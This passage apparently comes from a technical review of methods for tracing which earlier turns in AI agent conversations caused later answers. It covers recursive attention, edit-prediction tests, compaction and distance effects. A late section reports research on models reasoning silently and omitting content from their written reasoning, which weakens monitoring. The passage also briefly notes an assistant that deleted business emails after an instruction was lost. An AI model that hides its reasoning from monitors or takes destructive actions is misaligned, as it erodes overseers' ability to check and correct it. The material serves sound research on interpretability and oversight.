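In the main MTCABench tests, models read conversations they hadn't written, so their attention may not show how the text was produced. To test whether this mattered, Tang and colleagues had Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 regenerate the assistant's turns and then explain their own text. The researchers kept the recorded user messages and tool results. A recorded tool result makes sense only after the same request, so they generated up to eight versions of each tool call and accepted the first that matched the original. For ordinary replies, they generated four versions and kept the closest to the original.

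| Conversations | Model | Targets | Edge F1, flat | Edge F1, recursive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConFETTI | Llama 3.1 | 291 | 52.5% | 83.0% |
| ConFETTI | Qwen 2.5 | 242 | 49.6% | 79.8% |
| TauBench | Llama 3.1 | 398 | 32.1% | 58.7% |
| TauBench | Qwen 2.5 | 319 | 34.7% | 65.0% |

Recursion helped in all four cases, as it did when the models read other models' text. The benefit is therefore unlikely to come only from using a different reader.

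However, the models reproduced only 44 to 51 per cent of the tool calls, and Tang and colleagues kept a target only if the model had generated every assistant turn on its path. Longer chains were more likely to contain a failure and be excluded. The remaining ConFETTI targets had chains of 2.7 or 2.8 links on average, depending on the model, compared with 3.3 and 3.6 for all targets in the regenerated conversations. For TauBench's airline conversations, the only ones included here, the averages were 3.4 and 3.7, compared with 4.8 and 5.0.

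The selection probably made the task easier, especially for flat methods. Flat attention with Llama found 70 per cent of the original turns in its own ConFETTI conversations, twice the share it found in the main test. Some of the improvement may come from Llama reading its own text, but the experiment can't separate this from the effect of shorter chains. The experiment left out most of the long chains, where a method is most likely to lose the source.

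Tang and colleagues also checked whether the attention weights they computed from a finished transcript matched those the model had used while writing. For 36 turns by Llama, the two sets were nearly identical and ranked the earlier turns in the same order, but only when they included the original system prompt. Without it, the three highest-ranked turns matched in at most 8 per cent of cases. Attention weights computed from a saved conversation without its system prompt may therefore be quite different from those the model used.

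Because the experiment used the same kind of labels as the main test, it can't show whether those labels match the model's internal causes.

### Can the explanation predict an edit?

If the 15 per cent clause explains "68 dollars", someone who knows this should be able to predict what happens when the clause changes. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) uses prediction as a test of explanations. Its system, CHIVE, searches ordinary conversations for unexpected behavior and edits the prompt to find the cause.

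In one case, the call randomNum(10, 2) in a short program returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma 3 27B gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigating model renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30. The original names had evidently caused the mistake.

CHIVE works in four steps:

1. Generate 30 responses to each of thousands of prompts.
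2. Have a language model pick out unexpected behavior.
3. Have an agent edit the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, generating 30 new responses each time.
4. Have a separate judge decide how well these experiments support the agent's explanation.

The written explanations may be wrong, so Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured effects of the edits as the reference. They turn each selected edit into a claim that the edit will change the behavior's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. They leave out edits with effects in between.

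#### Tools that read activations didn't help

Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then had to estimate the probability that each claim was true. In the baseline condition it saw only the transcript and the claim. In the others it could also make up to five calls to one of three tools that read the target model's activations:

- An activation oracle is a model that answers questions about another model's activations.
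- A natural-language autoencoder describes the activation at a chosen token in words.
- A sparse autoencoder lists the features active at a token, each with a short description.

None of the tools improved the predictions. Karvonen and colleagues measured performance by the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, the tools changed this chance by between −0.012 and +0.004, depending on the settings, and every confidence interval included zero. Results were similar with a second target model and with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro making the predictions. Claude Fable 5 searched overnight for better prompts and settings for each tool but found none.

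The tools did affect the predictions. In the randomNum case, the natural-language autoencoder described Gemma as "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which helped the predictor identify the names as the problem. But other outputs left out the relevant information or were misleading, and the gains and losses cancelled out.

For causal claims, the tools usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but almost never how they were connected. The natural-language autoencoder explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6 per cent of the true claims. In the refund conversation, such a tool might show that the model was representing an open box and a deduction as it wrote "68", but not whether the answer would change if the customer hadn't opened the box. Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend treating causal claims based on these tools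 as suggestive evidence only.

An interpretability tool's agreement with a plausible story is weak evidence if a reader could have guessed the story without the tool. This is a second reason to compare the tool with a reader who sees only the transcript. In one published case, a model ignored a calculator's wrong answer and gave the correct one. An interpretability tool indicated that the model had already worked out the answer while reading the problem. When Karvonen and colleagues gave two older Claude models only a description of the behavior, both suggested this explanation as their first guess in all ten attempts.

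Asking the model about itself has a similar problem. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits would change their own behavior, and the predictions improved substantially. But a different model trained on the same data predicted the first model's behavior just as well. The improvement is therefore not evidence that a model has special access to its own reasons.

#### What CHIVE doesn't test

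About 91 per cent of the prompts in the main dataset came from ordinary chatbot conversations, and none was longer than 8,000 characters, or perhaps 2,000 tokens. Each behavior also needed a cause that an edit could isolate. Karvonen and colleagues point out that people most need interpretability tools when no such edit is possible. They see the failure on simpler cases as a bad but inconclusive sign for the harder ones.

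Like the deletion tests, CHIVE regenerates only the final response, so it could miss influence that reached the answer through an earlier reply.

The predictor could only read activations. Karvonen and colleagues excluded tools that change the prompt or the activations, because these could run the experiment or come close to it. The result is therefore not evidence for or against removal methods.

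Attribution graphs weren't among the tools tested either. They might do better, because an edge estimates how much one feature influenced another, and the three tools rarely produced that kind of statement. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that explaining causes may require access to a model's weights or circuits. But an ordinary attribution graph describes a single prompt with attention frozen, and an edit can change where the model attends. A fair test would give the predictor a graph along with the transcript and measure whether its predictions improve.

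## How do the methods fail as the source gets further away?

Most of the tests so far gave one average score for near and distant sources. A source can be far from the answer in the number of turns between them or in the number of links in the chain of dependence. In the refund conversation, the order number in turn 1 is five turns before the answer and four links away, through the summary, the tool result and the request. If the customer had chatted about headphones for 20 turns before asking about the refund, the order number would be 25 turns back but still four links away.

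If a method loses sources because too many turns separate them from the output, it needs a better way of scoring long texts, but if the sources are too many links away, it needs to follow more links.

### Turns and links

Tang and colleagues sorted the sources in their benchmark by both measures. A source here is a turn where a chain ends, such as a user's message. Its depth is the smallest number of links between it and the target. The table gives the percentage of sources found by averaged attention, as a mean over four models.

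| Data | Links to source | Flat, 1–4 turns back | Flat, 5–9 | Flat, 10+ | Recursive, 1–4 turns back | Recursive, 5–9 | Recursive, 10+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConFETTI | 1 | 65.0 | 39.7 | 31.8 | 90.4 | 92.6 | 95.5 |
| ConFETTI | 2–3 | 29.9 | 20.6 | 16.4 | 91.4 | 88.2 | 91.4 |
| ConFETTI | 4 or more | 0.0 | 7.7 | 6.2 | 90.0 | 86.8 | 93.5 |
| TauBench | 1 | 59.1 | 26.2 | 18.6 | 76.0 | 86.1 | 92.8 |
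| TauBench | 2–3 | 21.0 | 10.5 | 3.7 | 66.7 | 73.0 | 91.2 |
| TauBench | 4 or more | 3.3 | 6.0 | 0.4 | 6.7 | 87.6 | 95.6 |

Tang and colleagues conclude that most of the decline comes from the number of links, not the distance in turns. In the first column, which covers sources within four turns of the answer, position should have little effect, yet flat attention's score on ConFETTI falls from 65.0 per cent at one link to zero at four or more. At one link, the score falls only to 31.8 per cent over the whole range of turns.

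The zero is weak evidence, though. A source can be four links away within four turns only if every turn in between belongs to the chain, which is rare. Tang and colleagues count 15 sources in this cell and call it too small to interpret. The TauBench figures of 3.3 and 6.7 per cent fit that count, since they correspond to 2 and 4 successes in 60 attempts (15 sources with each of four models). The ConFETTI cell is probably small too.

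Without those cells, the two kinds of distance look about equally harmful to flat attention. On ConFETTI, going from one link to two or three within four turns lowers the score by 35 percentage points, and going from the nearest turns to the furthest at one link lowers it by 33. On TauBench, the drops are 38 and 41 points. Links still have an effect of their own, because flat attention's scores also fall as links increase in the other two columns. Among sources ten or more turns back, the scores drop from 31.8 to 6.2 per cent on ConFETTI and from 18.6 to 0.4 per cent on TauBench.

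Some of that drop may have other causes. The last group has no upper limit, so the sources with the most links may also be the furthest back. Deep chains in these conversations also run almost entirely through tool calls, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of depth and tool use.

The comparison between flat and recursive attention is cleaner, because the sources stay in place and only the number of links the method follows changes. On ConFETTI, the recursive version found 87 to 96 per cent of the sources in every cell. The same attention weights could therefore lead back to distant sources, which the flat version missed because of provenance collapse. Recursion also helped text similarity, raising the share of original turns found in chains of five or more links by more than 40 percentage points on both datasets.

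On TauBench, oddly, the recursive version did better on distant sources than on near ones. This may be because traces tend to drift back to the opening messages, where customers give their names and order numbers. Those messages are often the distant sources, and this measure doesn't penalise a trace for reaching them by the wrong route.

#### How many turns get any score

Tang and colleagues also measured signal coverage, the share of labelled turns that receive any score above zero, on TauBench with Qwen 2.5. Flat methods covered about 70 per cent of the turns one link away, fewer than 20 per cent at two links and almost none beyond three. The recursive versions covered more than 80 per cent at three, five and seven links, and more than 50 per cent at even numbers. Coverage is lower at even numbers because of tool requests, which the software often reaches through an automatic link that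 carries no score.

When distance is measured in turns, the flat methods' coverage had halved by two turns and was below 10 per cent beyond five. The recursive versions' coverage stayed above 75 per cent at 15 turns and beyond.

The flat methods have more signal than these figures show. An attention weight is never exactly zero, so a score of zero presumably means that a turn missed the shortlist of three. The labelled graphs contain eight or nine turns on average, so even a perfect shortlist would cover only about a third of them.

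### Failures that recursion leaves or adds

Each step of a recursive trace starts from the turns that the previous step chose, so an early mistake can misdirect the rest of the trace. In the airline conversation, flat attribution gave its highest score to the cancellation in turn 27. Suppose the eligibility decision in turn 24 had scored so much lower that the software dropped it. The trace would go from the cancellation to the tool call that made it, then to the booking number in that call, and perhaps to the user ID in turn 3. The chain would look complete and end at a correct source, but it would omit the customer's health and insurance.

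The software gives no warning when this happens. It discards links that are weak relative to the strongest one from the same turn, so it always keeps the strongest, however weak it is. The trace therefore shows a source even for a statement the model invented.

Tang and colleagues didn't measure how errors accumulate along a trace, but a simple calculation shows the risk. If each link has a 90 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, a chain of seven links has a 0.9⁷ = 48 per cent chance of being entirely right. On TauBench, roughly every second link joins a tool result to its request, and a fixed rule supplies those links. That leaves four of the seven to score, which raises the chance to 0.9⁴ = 66 per cent.

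The high percentages in the table are consistent with this, because a trace can end in the right place even if some of its links are wrong. The F1 for links measures whether the links themselves are right. With recursive attention, it was much lower on TauBench than on ConFETTI, where the chains are about half as long. Accumulating errors would produce this gap, but the datasets also differ in other ways.

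Recursion also can't make up for a poor scorer. On TauBench, it raised AttnTrace's F1 for links only from 8.7 to 9.2 per cent with the small model Phi-4-mini, but from 9.2 to 34.2 per cent with a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained for reasoning. The scores without recursion were nearly identical, so they don't predict how much recursion will help. AttnTrace's top-ranked turn is less reliably the right one than averaged attention's. In a trial on ConFETTI, following two turns per step instead of one raised AttnTrace's F1 from 37 to 42 per cent, while averaged attention gained less than one percentage point.

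LMLineage, the system that matches texts by similarity, loses distant sources more gradually. When a new sentence reuses earlier content, Hou and colleagues multiply the stored confidence c by the new similarity:

c′ = c × similarity

Suppose the assistant rewords a fact from a web page three times, and each version has a similarity of 0.72 to the one before. Multiplying the similarities gives the page a share of 0.72³, or about 37 per cent, and leaves the other 63 per cent to the model's own knowledge, even though the whole fact came from the page.

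Answers that combine several turns remain the hardest for Tokengeist, and some need more sources than it can return. Under the benchmark's labelling rules, a correct claim that something is the cheapest depends on all the prices compared, not only the lowest. If an agent looks up five hotels separately and then recommends the cheapest, all five tool results matter because any of them could have changed the recommendation. But Tokengeist follows at most three turns from each step. The cheapest hotel's result probably also gets most of the attention. If so, the cut-off would remove the other four.

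The limit of eight links per trace rarely mattered in the tests. Scores stopped improving at about four links on ConFETTI and eight on TauBench, close to each benchmark's average depth. But the longest TauBench chains have 17 links, so a trace can't reach the end of one unless a shorter route leads there.

### When the source has left the context

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a long conversation approaches that limit, software may drop the oldest messages or replace them with a summary, a step called compaction. Suppose it replaces the first four turns of the refund conversation with "80 dollars, less 15 per cent if the box is open". The tool result is then no longer in the text the model reads, so a method that examines only this text cannot find it.

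Recursion alone doesn't help. If the software inserts the summary as a system or user message, Tokengeist treats it as outside input and stops. If it's inserted as an assistant message, the next step searches the text before the summary, which no longer contains the tool result.

To trace an answer back past a summary, an investigator needs a log of the text the model was reading when it wrote the summary, and can then trace the summary to that text. The log has to show what the context contained at each moment, because a scoring model that is given the full transcript to explain a later answer can attend to a tool result that the original model couldn't see.

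Sometimes a model acts as it does because text is missing from its context. Hou and colleagues mention a reported incident in which an assistant deleted business emails after compaction had removed an instruction not to delete them. Scoring the remaining text couldn't reveal the effect of losing that instruction. One would have to restore it and replay the decision to see whether the assistant still deleted the emails.

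#### Storing the lineage as the agent runs

LMLineage avoids part of the problem by recording sources while they are still available. For each output sentence, it stores the position of the matching passage, the type and name of the source, and a confidence score. These records refer to the original documents without copying them, so someone has to keep the originals too.

Hou and colleagues also use the records to decide what to compact:

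1. After each turn, the software notes which documents the new sentences came from.
2. It marks a document as unused if no sentence in the last two turns came from it.
3. It acts if unused documents make up at least half of the text that it may compact, or exceed a set size of 3,000 to 6,000 tokens.
4. It replaces each unused document with one or two sentences and leaves everything else word for word.

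The software never compacts the user's messages or stored memories. An instruction not to delete emails would therefore survive if the user had typed it, but could disappear if it came from a retrieved document.

One test used ten synthetic sessions of six turns, each of which changed topic at turn 4. The software should have marked the first topic's web page as unused by turns 5 and 6. It did so in only three sessions, because in the other seven it had attributed the page's content to the user's question and never recorded the page as a source. It didn't mark the wrong document as unused in any session, but with only ten sessions, the true rate of that error could be as high as about 26 per cent.

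The test also never returned to the first topic, so it couldn't show what happens when an agent needs a compacted document again. If our customer had asked two unrelated questions after turn 4, the refund policy would have counted as unused, and the text that replaced it might have omitted the 15 per cent deduction. Hou and colleagues have not yet reported whether agents complete their tasks as well after this kind of compaction.

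Attribution can also be too slow. If it takes more than eight seconds, the software leaves the context unchanged. Without a GPU, medium and large contexts often exceeded that limit, so the software often failed to compact the contexts where compaction would have saved the most.

There is little evidence that the stored records help trace a source after compaction. Hou and colleagues illustrate one recorded session with two compactions, but leave to future work the rules for how a summary inherits the sources of the text it replaced. Without such rules, a trace would end at the summary, as an attention-based trace does.

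LMLineage's accuracy didn't fall as sessions grew from 3 to 40 turns. However, each session was made by joining separate cases, each with its own question and web pages, so the right source was probably always recent. The result shows that unrelated text did little harm, but it doesn't show how well the method traces distant sources.

### When the model never wrote the step down

Recursive attribution depends on the model writing out its intermediate steps. In turn 24, the airline agent stated that the customer was eligible, which gave the method a statement to trace further back. A model that could reach this conclusion without stating it might have written only "one moment, please", leaving no such statement to trace.

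Models are getting better at working this way. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests new models before their release, reports in the post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. In the paper behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

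In the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技. Earlier models had managed problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models were also better at following instructions to leave particular content out of their written reasoning, although AISI gave no figures on how often this happens in ordinary use.

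A forum post, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, used a broader set of tasks and estimated the horizon at roughly 15 to 40 minutes. Astra improved greatly on tasks that require several steps in a row, including n-hop look-up, in which each entry points to the next. The refund conversation has a similar structure, since the order number leads to a policy and the policy to a deduction. If a model does the look-up without writing out the steps, it leaves no intermediate text to trace.

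The trend may well continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without written steps when their initial training makes them better at predicting text. Some architecture changes have the same effect.

The effect on attribution depends on when the silent step happens. If the model does all its reasoning about the source while writing the answer, no earlier reply can substitute for the source. Removing the source should then lower the probability of the answer, so leave-one-out may identify the source more easily than if the model had summarized it in an earlier reply. Leave-one-out would still not show how the model got from the source to the answer. Circuit tracing might, if the features it uses represent the silent step.

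Tracing is harder when the model reaches a conclusion in one turn without writing it down, then uses it in a later one. Suppose the airline agent had worked out the customer's eligibility while writing "one moment, please". The conclusion would exist only in the model's internal vectors at those words. When the agent later promised a refund, attention might correctly point to that turn, but the next step would be to trace the sources of the polite phrase rather than those of the conclusion. Removing the insurance record could still reveal the record's influence, because it would also change those vectors.

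### Current runs are longer than the tests

The TauBench transcripts have 14 to 55 turns and average about 7,000 tokens, ranging from 4,161 to 12,495. ConFETTI conversations are shorter, at roughly 1,000 to 7,300 tokens. AISI's tests included written reasoning of tens of thousands of words, longer than any of the TauBench transcripts.

Agents can also work for longer than a TauBench conversation lasts. OpenAI reports that in a simulation of response times on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol about 75. If an agent acts every 15 seconds, it takes 160 steps in 40 minutes, about three times the number of turns in the longest TauBench conversation. Such runs also depend on what appears on the screen, whereas Tang and colleagues' benchmark contains only text.

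Chains of dependence may grow with the length of the run. The longest chain has about one link for every five turns on ConFETTI and one for every four on TauBench. At those rates, a run of 160 steps would have a chain of 30 to 40 links, more than the current limit of eight. If half of 36 links needed scoring and each had a 95 per cent chance of being right, the whole chain would be right about 40 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁸). The rates might not hold, though, because a long task often consists of parts that have little to do with one another.

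Other methods already had trouble at the lengths tested. ContextCite had fewer trials than a typical ConFETTI conversation has sentences, and the edges in turn-level graphs predicted the effects of real interventions less well as conversations grew from two turns to six. Tang and colleagues' recursive results are more encouraging because they showed no general decline with distance, but they came from small open models, and Tang and colleagues caution that larger models may behave differently. Their benchmark also leaves out very long sessions with stored memory, where the original source is most likely to have left the context.
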